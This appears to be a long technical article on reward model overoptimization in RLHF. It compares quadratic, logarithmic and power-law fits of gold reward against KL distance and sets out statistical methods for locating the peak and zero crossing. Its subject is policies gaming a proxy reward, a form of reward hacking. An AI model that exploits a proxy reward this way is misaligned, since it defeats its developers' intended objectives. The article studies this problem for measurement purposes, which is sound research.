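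It is more doubtful whether α and β stay constant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues tested a reward model trained on data from several rounds. It picked the preferred response in 74% of pairs from their base models, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from policies of earlier rounds. The better response becomes harder to identify as the responses improve.

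The same work includes a controlled experiment that favors retraining. Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of base-model responses, and another using the same number split evenly among base models, best-of-n sampling and earlier policies. All other settings were identical, and human raters clearly preferred the second policy. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when the total number of comparisons stays the same, although the experiment does not test the predicted factor of k.

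Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tracked gold reward over four rounds of RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million and 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They scored the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

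Gold scores in the first round became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. When each new round started again from the initial policy, scores in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL. The best variant trained each new proxy on all comparisons collected so far, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Improvements shrank with each round and leveled off after about three rounds, with a little overoptimization remaining after the fourth.

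This pattern differs from the predicted growth in proportion to k, but the successful variants do not match the formula's assumptions. A policy that returns to its starting point each round improves because the proxy is better, not because it accumulates distance or gold reward across rounds. Improving the proxy amounts to changing the coefficients, which the formula holds constant.

Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from the previous round's final policy, as the formula describes, and this performed worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better and gave steady improvement, but it did not catch up with a full restart.

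The failure of continued training does not cleanly refute the formula, because the formula multiplies losses as well as gains. Each round that runs past d0 leaves the policy further below zero. A fair test would stop every round near its peak and check whether each round adds as much as the one before. Wolf and colleagues instead trained every round for the same number of steps and found that policies already overoptimized were hard to recover.

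Part of the early improvement may come from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and the first round here had only 1,000. More data doesn't explain all of the improvement, because proxies trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round.

Aouad and colleagues found that the highest attainable gold reward grows roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, which may explain why accumulating data would bring diminishing returns. If the peak were proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 would raise it by 5%, and going from 3,000 to 4,000 by less than 2%. All four rounds together would raise it by about 10%, compared with the fourfold increase in the formula for retraining. However, their proof requires the pairs to be chosen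 without knowledge of the rewards. Retraining chooses them with a policy shaped by earlier labels, a case they leave to future work.

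## The two curves scaled to the same peak, and other formulas that were tried

If we measure distance as a multiple of the peak distance, x = d/d*, and gold reward as a fraction of the peak height R*, the quadratic form becomes 2x − x² and the logarithmic form becomes x(1 − log x). Each formula therefore has a single shape, scaled horizontally by d* and vertically by R*.

| x = d/d* | KL relative to the peak | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
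|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| e ≈ 2.72 | 7.39 | −1.95 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | −15 | −3.05 |
| 10 | 100 | −80 | −13.0 |

The position and height of the peak determine both coefficients of each formula. Suppose two policies both peak at 50 nats with a gold reward of 1.5, but then one declines gently and the other collapses. The quadratic curve that matches this peak is the same for both policies, and so is the logarithmic curve. A least-squares fit to all the points would give some weight to the later ones, but it could follow them only by moving the curve's peak away from the observed peak.

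At ten times the peak distance, the losses given by the two formulas differ by a factor of six, even though the peaks have exactly the same position and height. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same difficulty with two curves that relate benchmark scores to training compute. One is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and the other is an S-shaped curve that levels off. Both closely matched the scores they were fitted to. Later evaluations showed a difference between them, but which one extrapolated better varied between training runs and benchmarks.

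### The bend at the peak

The quadratic curve is 1 − (x − 1)², and near the peak the logarithmic curve is approximately 1 − (x − 1)²/2. The quadratic curve therefore bends twice as sharply there, which is the main difference that data near the peak can test. The quadratic curve stays within 5% of its maximum gain from 0.60 to 1.50 times the peak's KL, and the logarithmic curve does so from 0.49 to 1.77 times the peak's KL.

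The test requires precise measurements. At 1.2 times the peak distance, the quadratic curve is 4% below the peak and the logarithmic curve is 1.9% below it. If the peak height is 1.5 standard deviations of gold reward, the two curves differ by about 0.03 standard deviations.

Before the peak, the two curves differ most at about a fifth of the peak distance, where the quadratic curve has reached 36% of its maximum and the logarithmic curve 52%. One formula can therefore fit better mainly because it matches how gold reward rises. That is weak evidence about how gold reward falls after the peak, particularly since Gao and colleagues doubt the logarithmic form near the origin.

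### A family that contains both formulas

Both formulas belong to a family with a third coefficient, the exponent γ:

R(d) = d(α − βd^γ).

Take α, β and γ to be positive. The slope is α − (1 + γ)βd^γ, so the peak lies where d*^γ = α/((1 + γ)β). Gold reward returns to zero where d0^γ = α/β. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (d0/d*)^γ = 1 + γ, or

d0 = (1 + γ)^(1/γ) · d*.

The height of the peak is R* = αd*γ/(1 + γ). Using d* and R* to eliminate α and β leaves

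R/R* = [(1 + γ)x − x^(1+γ)]/γ.

At γ = 1 this is the quadratic form, 2x − x². The general formula can be written as x[1 − (x^γ − 1)/γ]. As γ shrinks to zero, (x^γ − 1)/γ tends to log x, so the curve tends to the logarithmic form, x(1 − log x), and the factor (1 + γ)^(1/γ) tends to e.

| γ | Sharpness of the bend | d0/d* | KL at zero crossing relative to the peak | R/R* at x = 2 | R/R* at x = 10 |
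|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 0.61 | −13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.59 | 6.73 | 0.56 | −15.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 5.96 | 0.49 | −21.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.06 | 0.34 | −33.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 | −80 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 | 3.00 | −1 | −485 |

The second column is the size of the scaled curve's second derivative at the peak, which equals 1 + γ. Within this family, curves that bend more sharply at the peak always cross zero earlier and fall more steeply.

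The curve can cross zero later than e times the peak distance. The scaled expression still holds if γ lies between −1 and 0 and both α and β are negative. At γ = −1/2 it becomes 2√x − x, which crosses zero at four times the peak distance, or 16 times the KL at the peak. These curves start vertically, as the logarithmic form does.

### What Gao and colleagues tried

In an appendix on the reinforcement learning formula, Gao and colleagues write that ideally every form would have a finite slope at the origin. One of the two attempts they describe used the power-law family above, whose slope at the origin is α. It needed the extra coefficient, and the best fits had small values of γ. They point out that for small γ the power law approximates the logarithmic form, which they kept.

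They give no numbers for γ, but a small γ has little effect on the zero crossing. Raising γ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the KL at which the crossing occurs by 9%. The choice of formula matters more in the far tail. At a hundred times the peak distance, the loss is 360 times the maximum gain under the logarithmic form and 485 times under the power law.

With a small γ, the starting slope α = (1 + 1/γ)R*/d* is finite but still unrealistically steep. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, R*/d* = 0.2, so the slope is 2.2 for γ = 0.1 and 20.2 for γ = 0.01. Both exceed 1.41, the most any policy can gain per unit of distance when gold rewards are normally distributed. The logarithmic form's infinite starting slope does little harm by comparison, because in the same example its curve exceeds that limit only below 0.0003 nats.

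The other attempt was

R(d) = d(α − β log(1 + d)),

which has a starting slope of α and needs no third coefficient. Gao and colleagues rejected it because it extrapolated substantially worse. It crosses zero at d0 = exp(α/β) − 1, and its peak satisfies

log(1 + d*) + d*/(1 + d*) = α/β,

which has to be solved numerically. For small d, log(1 + d) is close to d, so the formula behaves like the quadratic form. For large d it is close to log d. The ratio of the zero crossing to the peak therefore runs from 2 to e as α/β increases.

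| α/β | d* | KL at peak | d0 | d0/d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.0027 | 0.105 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.58 | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.7 | 6.39 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 53.7 | 19.1 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 2,980 | 147 | 2.70 |

Although the ratio varies, the data after the peak don't affect it. A peak at 53.7 nats requires α/β = 3, which puts the crossing at 2.60 times the peak distance. The formula therefore still gives the same tail to any two policies with the same peak.

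The shape of the log(1 + d) curve also depends on the unit of KL, because the 1 stands for a distance of one, and nothing about language models suggests that the curve should change its behavior at one nat. Switching from nats to bits produces a different set of curves, so a fit in bits could place the crossing elsewhere. The same switch changes the coefficients of the logarithmic form but not its curve.

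Replacing the 1 with a learned coefficient ε removes this dependence. Gao and colleagues mention this option and note that it adds another degree of freedom. It also gives a second family of formulas connecting the quadratic and logarithmic forms. Since log(ε + d) = log ε + log(1 + d/ε), the formula behaves like the quadratic form when ε is much larger than d, and like the logarithmic form when ε is much smaller.

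### What a third coefficient buys and costs

When γ is a free parameter, the zero crossing is estimated from the data. A run whose gold reward falls sharply after the peak will get a larger γ and an earlier crossing than one whose gold reward falls slowly, even if their peaks coincide.

The estimate still depends on which family of formulas is fitted. The power law with γ = 0.5 matches a curve with a sharpness of 1.5, halfway between the two original formulas, and crosses zero at 2.25 times the peak distance. The formula with log(ε + d) matches the same curve with ε = d* and crosses zero at 2.30 times the peak distance. The crossings nearly agree, but at ten times the peak distance the power law gives a loss of 33 times the maximum gain, while the other formula gives 24 times. A third coefficient can improve the estimate of a crossing not far beyond the data, but it helps much less with the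 tail.

It requires data that extend well past the peak. Moving γ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the scaled curve by 1% of the peak height at 1.2 times the peak distance, 7% at 1.5 times and 27% at twice the distance. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can reach those distances with 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times the training steps needed to reach the peak. Reaching them with best-of-n is much harder. In the earlier example, which peaks at 147 samples per prompt, it takes about 860 samples, 22,000 samples and 24 million samples per prompt.

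Fisheries scientists have long used the same function, with d as the biomass of a fish stock and R as the biomass it adds in a year. Growth is zero when there are no fish and when the stock reaches the most its environment can support, and it peaks in between. *SubsidyExplorer*, which models the effects of fishing subsidies, uses this function under the name Pella–Tomlinson model, including the factor (1 + γ)^(1/γ), with φ in place of γ.

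*Sustainable reference points for multispecies coral reef fisheries* tried to estimate the exponent from data on reef fish, but the fit did not converge. According to the paper, this was probably because a range of exponents fitted about equally well. It then compared how well four fixed versions, including the quadratic and the logarithmic, predicted observations left out of the fit. The logarithmic version did best. This result is not evidence about reward models, but the same numerical problem can arise wherever the data do not determine the exponent.

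R/d, which equals α − βd^γ, has the same form as ecology's theta-logistic model, in which a population's growth rate declines as the population grows. *Evolution of population dynamics following invasion by a non‐native predator* fitted the model to populations filmed every eight days for three months, and warns that different combinations of the initial growth rate and the exponent can fit with similar likelihood. *Protection reveals density-dependent dynamics in fish populations* dropped the model from part of its analysis, citing a similar trade-off between the model's coefficients.

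The formula for the starting slope shows that if the data fix R* and d*, α must change whenever γ does. In the reinforcement learning example, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers α from 2.2 to 1.2 and β from 1.64 to 0.67. Yet the two curves differ by less than 1.5% of the peak height between 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak distance, and the distance at which they cross zero changes by only 4%. In a three-coefficient fit, α and β are therefore poor quantities to interpret or compare between runs, while d*, R* and d0 are more stable.

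Fixing some coefficients on a grid is one way around the numerical difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this for a three-coefficient curve of reward against compute, because fitting all three directly was hard. The researchers tried 71 values of the final level and 100 of the midpoint, fitted the remaining coefficient for each pair and kept the best fit. The final levels from three repeated training runs varied by ±0.015, and the researchers took 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error.

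The power-law family is easier to fit because the formula is linear in α and β for any fixed γ. Only γ needs a grid search, and ordinary regression finds α and β at each grid value. If the error barely changes across the grid, the data do not determine γ, and reporting the range of zero crossings is more honest than reporting only the one from the best fit.

### Every member has to fall

Gold reward never levels off under these formulas for any γ above zero. When α and β are positive, βd^γ eventually exceeds α, however small β is, so the curve peaks, crosses zero and falls without limit. Even with α = 0.8 and β = 0.001, the quadratic form peaks at d = 400, a KL divergence of 160,000 nats.

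When β is above zero, the logarithmic form has a peak at exp(α/β − 1) for every value of α, including negative ones. It cannot describe a policy whose gold reward declines from the first step, because its curve starts out vertical and so always rises at first, however briefly. The quadratic form can, if α is negative.

A positive β requires only that the curve flatten, not that the data show a decline. Suppose a policy's gold reward is 1 − e^(−d), which rises toward 1 and never turns down. Someone measures it without error from d = 0 to d = 2 and fits each formula by least squares, weighting every distance equally.

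| | Quadratic | Logarithmic | True curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.861 | 0.620 | – |
| β | 0.222 | 0.259 | – |
| Largest error up to d = 2 | 0.033 | 0.028 | – |
| Peak distance | 1.93 | 4.04 | none |
| Zero crossing | 3.87 | 10.98 | none |

Both fits look good on a chart, but gold reward returns to zero at 15 nats in the quadratic form and at about 120 nats in the logarithmic form, where the true values are 0.98 and almost exactly 1. More measurements within the same range would not help, because the data have no noise.

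Such a policy is plausible. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways gold reward can respond to stronger optimization: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Gao and colleagues fitted only the second shape. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that gold reward under best-of-n can also level off or return to the initial policy's average, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed. They prove that the curve can have no more turning points than the graph of average gold reward against proxy rank, which allows more than one peak.

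In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the best attainable gain never falls. With x = 1 set at the point where the comparison data stop this gain from growing, the curve is a straight line up to x = 1 and constant after it. The law describes the best policy within a budget, which may leave part of the budget unused, so a policy that keeps optimizing its proxy past x = 1 can still get worse. The law does not determine by how much.

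## Estimating the peak and the zero crossing from data

For each value of n or each training checkpoint, the data include a distance d, an average gold reward R and the standard error of R. The five steps are to plot R/d, fit the coefficients, compute the peak with an interval, refit with the other formula, and predict R at the largest distances from the measurements at smaller ones.

### Plotting gold reward per unit of distance

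If the quadratic form holds, R/d equals α − βd, so its plot against d is a straight line. If the logarithmic form holds, R/d equals α − β log d, so its plot against log d is a straight line. In both cases, the line has intercept α and slope −β.

Points that follow the logarithmic form fall steeply and then flatten when plotted against d, while points that follow the quadratic form fall slowly and then steeply when plotted against log d. If neither plot is straight and the data show both bends, the data lie between the two formulas, and the power-law family with an exponent between 0 and 1 may describe them better than either.

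The left side of these plots is less reliable because dividing R by d also divides its error by d. A standard error of 0.08 in R becomes 0.03 at d = 2.4 but 0.8 at d = 0.1. The log d axis makes this worse by spreading out the smallest distances. Error bars on R/d show which points to disregard.

### Fitting α and β

Both formulas are linear in α and β, so ordinary least squares can fit them. The quadratic form needs a regression of R on d and d², and the logarithmic form needs a regression of R on d and d log d. In each case β is the second coefficient with its sign reversed. Neither regression has a constant term, because R is zero at the initial policy by definition. Anyone who uses win rates in place of gold reward needs to subtract the initial policy's win rate first.

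The regression should use R, not R/d. Fitting a line to R/d gives a point at d = 0.5 a hundred times the weight of a point at d = 5, although R may be measured no more precisely at 0.5.

The fit's output should include the covariance of the two estimates as well as their standard errors. In the earlier best-of-n example, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and the peak is at d = 2. If a researcher measures gold reward at ten evenly spaced distances from 0.6 to 2.4 (about 3 to 860 samples), each with an independent standard error of 0.08, the standard errors are 0.066 for α and 0.034 for β, and the correlation between the estimates is 0.97. When the fit overestimates α, it almost always overestimates β too, so their ratio is more precise than it would be if the errors in α and β were independent.

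### An interval for the peak

Write ρ for the ratio α/β, which determines the peak in both formulas. The delta method approximates the error of a ratio by treating small errors as linear:

(SE(ρ)/ρ)² ≈ (SE(α)/α)² + (SE(β)/β)² − 2 Cov(α, β)/(αβ).

In the example, the relative error of ρ is 9%. Without the covariance term it would appear to be 19%.

The next step is from ρ to the peak. In the quadratic form, log d* = log ρ − log 2. A small change in ρ changes log ρ by the same fraction, so

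SE(log d*) = SE(ρ)/ρ.

In the logarithmic form, log d* = ρ − 1, so

SE(log d*) = SE(ρ) = ρ · SE(ρ)/ρ.

For the same relative error in α/β, the error in log d* is therefore α/β times as large in the logarithmic form as in the quadratic form. At α/β = 3, overestimating the ratio by 10% multiplies the estimated KL at the peak by 1.1² = 1.21 in the quadratic form and by e^0.6 = 1.82 in the logarithmic form.

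This comparison holds the relative error fixed, but two fits to the same data would have different relative errors. In the logarithmic form, the relative error also depends on the unit of KL, because switching from nats to bits adds 0.18 to α/β. The error in log d* does not depend on the unit, so it is the better one to report.

Suppose each formula is correct, the peaks coincide, and both are fitted to the same number of equally noisy measurements, spread evenly from zero to 1.5 times the peak distance. The error in log d* is then about 1.9 times as large for the logarithmic form as for the quadratic form, whatever the value of α/β, mainly because the logarithmic curve bends half as sharply at its peak. If the same number of measurements is spread only from zero to the peak, the error roughly triples for the quadratic form and doubles for the logarithmic form.

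The zero crossing is a fixed multiple of the peak distance, so it has the same relative error and adds no information about the data. Multiplying both ends of the peak's interval by 2 or e, depending on the formula, gives the interval for the crossing. This interval is valid only if the formula holds as far out as the crossing.

### When the interval has no upper end

The delta method always gives a finite, symmetric interval, even when the data cannot rule out a peak at any distance. Fieller's method avoids this. For each candidate ratio ρ, it asks whether α − ρβ could be zero given the errors, and it keeps every ρ that passes:

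(α − ρβ)² ≤ t² [Var(α) − 2ρ Cov(α, β) + ρ² Var(β)].

Here t is the usual critical value, 2.31 for 95% confidence with ten measurements and two coefficients. The inequality is quadratic in ρ, and its solutions form a bounded interval only if β is more than t standard errors from zero. Halving the endpoints gives the interval for d* in the quadratic form, and subtracting 1 from them and then exponentiating gives it in the logarithmic form.

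Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, describe the cases by drawing an ellipse of plausible values around the two estimates. The plausible ratios are the slopes of the lines through the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the axis on which the denominator is zero, some of these lines are vertical or nearly so, and the ratio has no upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every ratio is plausible. The paper also cites proofs that any method whose intervals are always bounded can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount.

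The table applies both methods to the example. The second row also uses ten measurements with the same noise, but they end at d = 1.5, which corresponds to about 25 samples. Both rows assume that the estimates equal the true coefficients.

| Measured range of d | β in standard errors | 95% interval for d*, delta method | 95% interval for d*, Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 2.4 | 5.9 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
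| 0.6 to 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 to 3.5 | above 1.3, no upper limit |

In the second row, the delta method suggests a peak no farther than 3.5, but Fieller's method shows that the data support only a lower limit. It also allows slightly negative values of β, for which the curve has no peak.

The difference also matters in practice. *Ratios of Parameters* (Lye and Hirschberg) estimates the national income per person at which sulfur dioxide pollution stops rising, using a quadratic fitted to 2,314 measurements from 267 monitoring sites. The delta method puts the turning point between $9,400 and $16,200, within the data, which end at $18,100. Fieller's interval runs from $10,000 to $26,700, so the data are compatible with pollution not falling anywhere in the observed range. In earlier simulations from *Confidence bounds for the extremum determined by a quadratic regression* (Lye and Hirschberg, 2004),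 Fieller's intervals could contain the true turning point far more reliably than the delta method's unless the squared term was estimated very precisely.

Another option is to make the peak a coefficient. *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (2009) rewrites the quadratic in terms of its curvature and the location and height of its maximum. The gold reward curve always starts at zero, so only d* and R* remain to be estimated. A bootstrap then resamples the data many times, refits the curve each time and records the spread of the peaks. Resamples with β at or below zero must count as having no peak, because dropping them would hide the cases that make Fieller's interval unbounded.

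### Testing whether gold reward turns down

β can be positive even when gold reward only flattens, so a fall within the measured range needs a separate test. *With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) gives a test for a hump. The fitted slope must be significantly positive at the smallest measured distance and significantly negative at the largest, each in a one-sided test. The test works for any formula with a linear term and one known curved term, provided that the slope only rises or only falls as distance grows, so it applies to both d² and d log d.

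Gold reward usually rises clearly at first, so whether the data show a peak depends on the test at the largest distance. The slope at that distance is α − 2βd in the quadratic form and α − β − β log d in the logarithmic form. In the longer run of the example, the slope at d = 2.4 is −0.16 with a standard error of 0.10. This is 1.6 standard errors below zero, short of the 1.86 needed at the 5% level, even though β is 5.9 standard errors above zero.

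Lind and Mehlum show that their test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% Fieller interval for the peak lies inside the measured range. In the example, that interval is 1.7 to 2.5 and extends past the last measurement. Someone using the 90% delta-method interval, which ends at 2.3, would wrongly conclude that the data pass the test.

They illustrate the problem with a regression of income inequality on the logarithm of national income, using 232 observations from 29 countries. Both coefficients are more than 2.7 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the highest income is only 1.85 standard errors from zero. The hump is significant at the 5% level, but less so than either coefficient.

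### False turning points

Every interval and test so far assumes that the fitted formula is the true one. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, argues that this assumption makes quadratic regressions unsuitable for detecting U-shapes. He finds that, under realistic conditions, they can show a turning point every time in data generated by y = log x, which has none. The false-positive rates he reports come from Lind and Mehlum's more careful test, which he considers valid only if the true relationship is quadratic.

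The earlier example, in which gold reward follows 1 − e^(−d), shows how this can happen. The true slope at d = 2 is +0.14, but the quadratic fitted to distances from 0 to 2 has a slope of −0.03 there. With enough measurements, that downturn would be significant under the test. The logarithmic form fitted to the same data has a slope of +0.18 at the same point, so fitting both formulas would reveal the problem.

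*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) explains where such downturns come from. A published study fitted a quadratic to workers' creativity against their use of AI and reported that creativity declines at high use. On the seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the observations lay between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. The regression had to match a steep rise among the many low values, and a parabola that rises steeply and then flattens must eventually fall. When Simonsohn removed the observations below 2, the fitted downturn disappeared.

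Removing the smallest distances is a weaker check for gold reward, because both formulas must still pass through zero at d = 0. A quadratic matched to 1 − e^(−d) only at d = 1 and d = 2 peaks at d = 2.08, barely farther out than before. A better check is to set the formula aside near the suspected peak and examine only the measurements beyond it.

Simonsohn's two-lines test checks for a U-shape by fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. Both slopes must be significant and have opposite signs. The lines need not meet, because each estimates only an average slope. Simonsohn warns that splitting the data at the quadratic's own maximum, as he and a colleague had earlier proposed, performs poorly, and he provides an algorithm that chooses a better breakpoint. The standard errors must also allow for noise that varies along the curve. Otherwise, in some cases,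 the test reports a false U-shape about 20% of the time.

The two-lines test can establish that gold reward falls at large distances, but locating the peak precisely or estimating the zero crossing still requires a formula.

### Refitting with the other formula

Simonsohn distinguishes sampling error, which comes from limited data, from specification error, which comes from using the wrong formula. Intervals for the peak reflect only sampling error. Fitting both formulas to the same data gives a rough idea of the specification error.

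Suppose gold reward truly follows the scaled quadratic curve 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1 and crosses zero at x = 2. Dividing it by x gives 2 − x. A logarithmic curve that agrees with it at x = 0.4 and x = 0.8 must satisfy

α − β log 0.4 = 1.6 and α − β log 0.8 = 1.2.

Subtracting gives β = 0.4/log 2 = 0.577, and then α = 1.071. From 0 to 0.8, the two curves differ by at most about 5% of the peak height. But the logarithmic curve peaks at exp(α/β − 1) = 2.35, at a height of 1.36, and crosses zero at 6.4 instead of 2. In terms of KL, its peak is 5.5 times too far out and its zero crossing is ten times too far out.

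Matching the curves at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, on either side of the peak, requires α − β log 0.5 = 1.5 and α − β log 1.5 = 0.5, which give β = 1/log 3 = 0.910 and α = 0.869. The logarithmic curve then peaks at 0.96, 4% below the true location. Its height is 0.87, which is 13% too low, and its zero crossing is at 2.6, which is 69% too high in KL.

Matching two points is a simplification, since a regression uses all the data. The next table shows least-squares fits of the logarithmic form to noiseless data from the same true quadratic, with measurements spaced evenly from zero to various maximum distances. The misfit is the root-mean-square gap between the curves, as a percentage of the true peak height.

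| Data end at x | Misfit | Fitted peak (true value 1) | Fitted zero crossing (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 4.73 | 12.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.8% | 2.43 | 6.6 |
| 1.2 | 4.0% | 1.61 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 1.12 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 11.2% | 0.82 | 2.2 |

If the data stop at or before the peak, even the peak's estimated location depends on the choice of formula. With data up to 1.5 times the peak distance, fitting the wrong formula puts the peak within 12% of its true location but the zero crossing 50% too far out. Measurements on both sides of the peak therefore locate it fairly well, but the estimated zero crossing still depends on the choice of formula until the measurements come close to it.

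The small misfits in the first rows show that a good fit is weak evidence for a formula. The logarithmic form and a quadratic in d fitted Rafailov and colleagues' data about equally well. The researchers judged each model on 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If optimization raised the win rate by 20 points at the peak, a gap of 5% of the peak height would be 1 point, which is less than the standard error.

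Comparing the formulas prompt by prompt is more sensitive, because random variation that affects both predictions cancels. Aouad and colleagues did this for two formulas relating the highest gold reward to the number of comparisons M, one using √log M and the other log M. With their smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the formulas explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance respectively under best-of-n, and the fits were not significantly different in a paired test. With their largest proxy and another optimization method, the figures were 97.0% and 96.3%, and √log M fit significantly better in the same test (p = 0.002).

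If the data do not distinguish between the formulas, they support a fairly narrow range for the peak and a wide one for the zero crossing. In the row that ends at 1.5, the crossing is at 4 times the true peak's KL under one formula and 9.2 times under the other.

### Holding out the largest distances

The last step is to refit each formula without the largest distances and compare its predictions with the omitted measurements, as Gao and colleagues did. This test is demanding because the curves separate quickly beyond the fitted range. The logarithmic curve matched at x = 0.4 and 0.8 is within 0.05 of the true value up to x = 0.8, but at x = 1.2 it predicts 1.16 instead of 0.96.

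The prediction error must be judged against its uncertainty, which includes both the errors in the fitted coefficients and the noise in the held-out points. If both formulas predict the held-out data equally well, the test does not distinguish them. If only one predicts the data well, that supports using it up to the largest distance measured, which may be well short of the zero crossing. The final estimates should then come from a fit to all the data.

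It is best to choose the cutoff and the formula before looking at the held-out part. Selecting a formula because it fits the whole curve uses the held-out points, even if the coefficients are fitted without them.

### Common errors

The initial policy's average gold score is an estimate, and an error in it shifts every value of R by the same amount. This distorts R/d most near d = 0. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, R/d rises by 0.5 at d = 0.1 but only by 0.025 at d = 2. R/d then climbs steeply as d approaches 0, much as it would under the logarithmic form. Adding a constant term to the regression can help detect this. A constant clearly different from zero suggests either an error in the initial score or a formula that fails at small distances.

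Checkpoints from one training run are not independent measurements, because each policy develops from the previous one. A run that happens to go badly will have low gold reward at many checkpoints in a row. Saving more checkpoints makes the standard errors smaller without showing how much another run would differ. Best-of-n has the same problem, because Gao and colleagues calculated scores for all intermediate values of n from the same responses. This makes the curve smooth, but an unusual set of responses affects neighboring points together.

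Ignoring such dependence can make a weak result look strong. *Anchored Exploration in Product Evolution* (2026), a study of semiconductor designs, tested the slope at one end of a fitted quadratic. The test gave p < 0.001 when it treated groups of related designs as independent, but p = 0.13 when it used whole product families as the units. For gold reward, the remedy is to repeat the training with several random seeds and resample whole runs in the bootstrap. Resampling whole prompts, with their scores at every distance, preserves the dependence that comes from reusing the same prompts.

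Fitting one curve to pooled data from proxies of different quality gives a peak that matches none of them. The earlier logarithmic curves with α = 0.6 peak at 7.4 nats for β = 0.30 and at 403 nats for β = 0.15. A single curve fitted to both over the same distances has β = 0.225 and peaks at 28 nats. Each proxy needs its own β, although a joint fit can share α if the data support it.

The error can be worse when the pooled runs reach different KL distances. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, performed worst and reached much higher KL than the larger ones under the same settings. In a pooled fit, the points at high KL would come mostly from the weakest policy. The fitted curve could then turn down even if no single policy got worse.

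Taking the highest measured point as the peak, as Aouad and colleagues do, tends to overstate the height. Among ten equally good settings with independent errors, the highest measurement exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Choosing the best distance on half of the prompts and measuring its gold reward on the other half corrects this. The same split gives a fair test of the downturn, because comparing the last point with a maximum chosen from the same data makes a decline look larger than it is.

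## What measured curves show at and beyond the peak

Published best-of-n experiments end at about d = 3. Reinforcement learning experiments have gone several times farther, but researchers have measured their distances in different ways. The table lists the largest numerical distances that three studies report. One of these studies, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with public models.

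| Study | Optimization | Largest KL (nats) | Largest d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n, 60,000 samples | 10.0 | 3.16 | Rises, then falls |
| Coste and colleagues | Best-of-n, 12,500 samples | 8.4 | 2.90 | Falls with noisy labels; fall hard to see without them |
| Aouad and colleagues | Best-of-n, 8,192 samples | 8.0 | 2.83 | Peak taken as the highest measured point |
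| Coste and colleagues | PPO, mostly 3,000 steps | over 150 in some runs, by a different estimate | unclear | Rises, then falls |

### The advance prediction for best-of-n

When Gao and colleagues extended their best-of-n runs from 1,000 samples to 60,000 to test the quadratic form, d increased by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

Even so, a 30% extension in distance is enough to distinguish the two formulas. Suppose gold reward follows the quadratic form, and someone fits the logarithmic form by least squares to rewards at evenly spaced distances up to 1,000 samples. At 60,000 samples, the fitted curve is then too high by 1.66β for any α, where β is the true quadratic coefficient. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, true gold reward falls from 0.76 at 1,000 samples to 0.53 at 60,000, while the logarithmic fit rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. A power law with exponent γ = 0.5, halfway between the two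 formulas in sharpness, is off by 0.85β at 60,000 samples when fitted the same way, or 0.17 in this example.

The correct prediction is therefore evidence about the shape of the fall, at least up to d = 3.16. In the example, the fall steepens from a slope of −0.17 per unit of d at 1,000 samples to −0.46 at 60,000. The test is weaker for larger proxies because their β is smaller. At β = 0.05, the two formulas differ by only 0.08 at 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues show the agreement in a chart but report no numerical prediction errors, so it is unclear how tightly the data constrain the exponent.

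The same chart shows held-out fits for reinforcement learning. These mainly test whether the early part of a curve determines its coefficients, because the researchers had already seen the later measurements when they chose the formula.

Among the rejected formulas for reinforcement learning, the one with log(1 + d) extrapolated substantially worse, and the best power-law fits had small exponents. Within the measured range, the fall in gold reward under reinforcement learning therefore seems to steepen more slowly with d than a parabola would.

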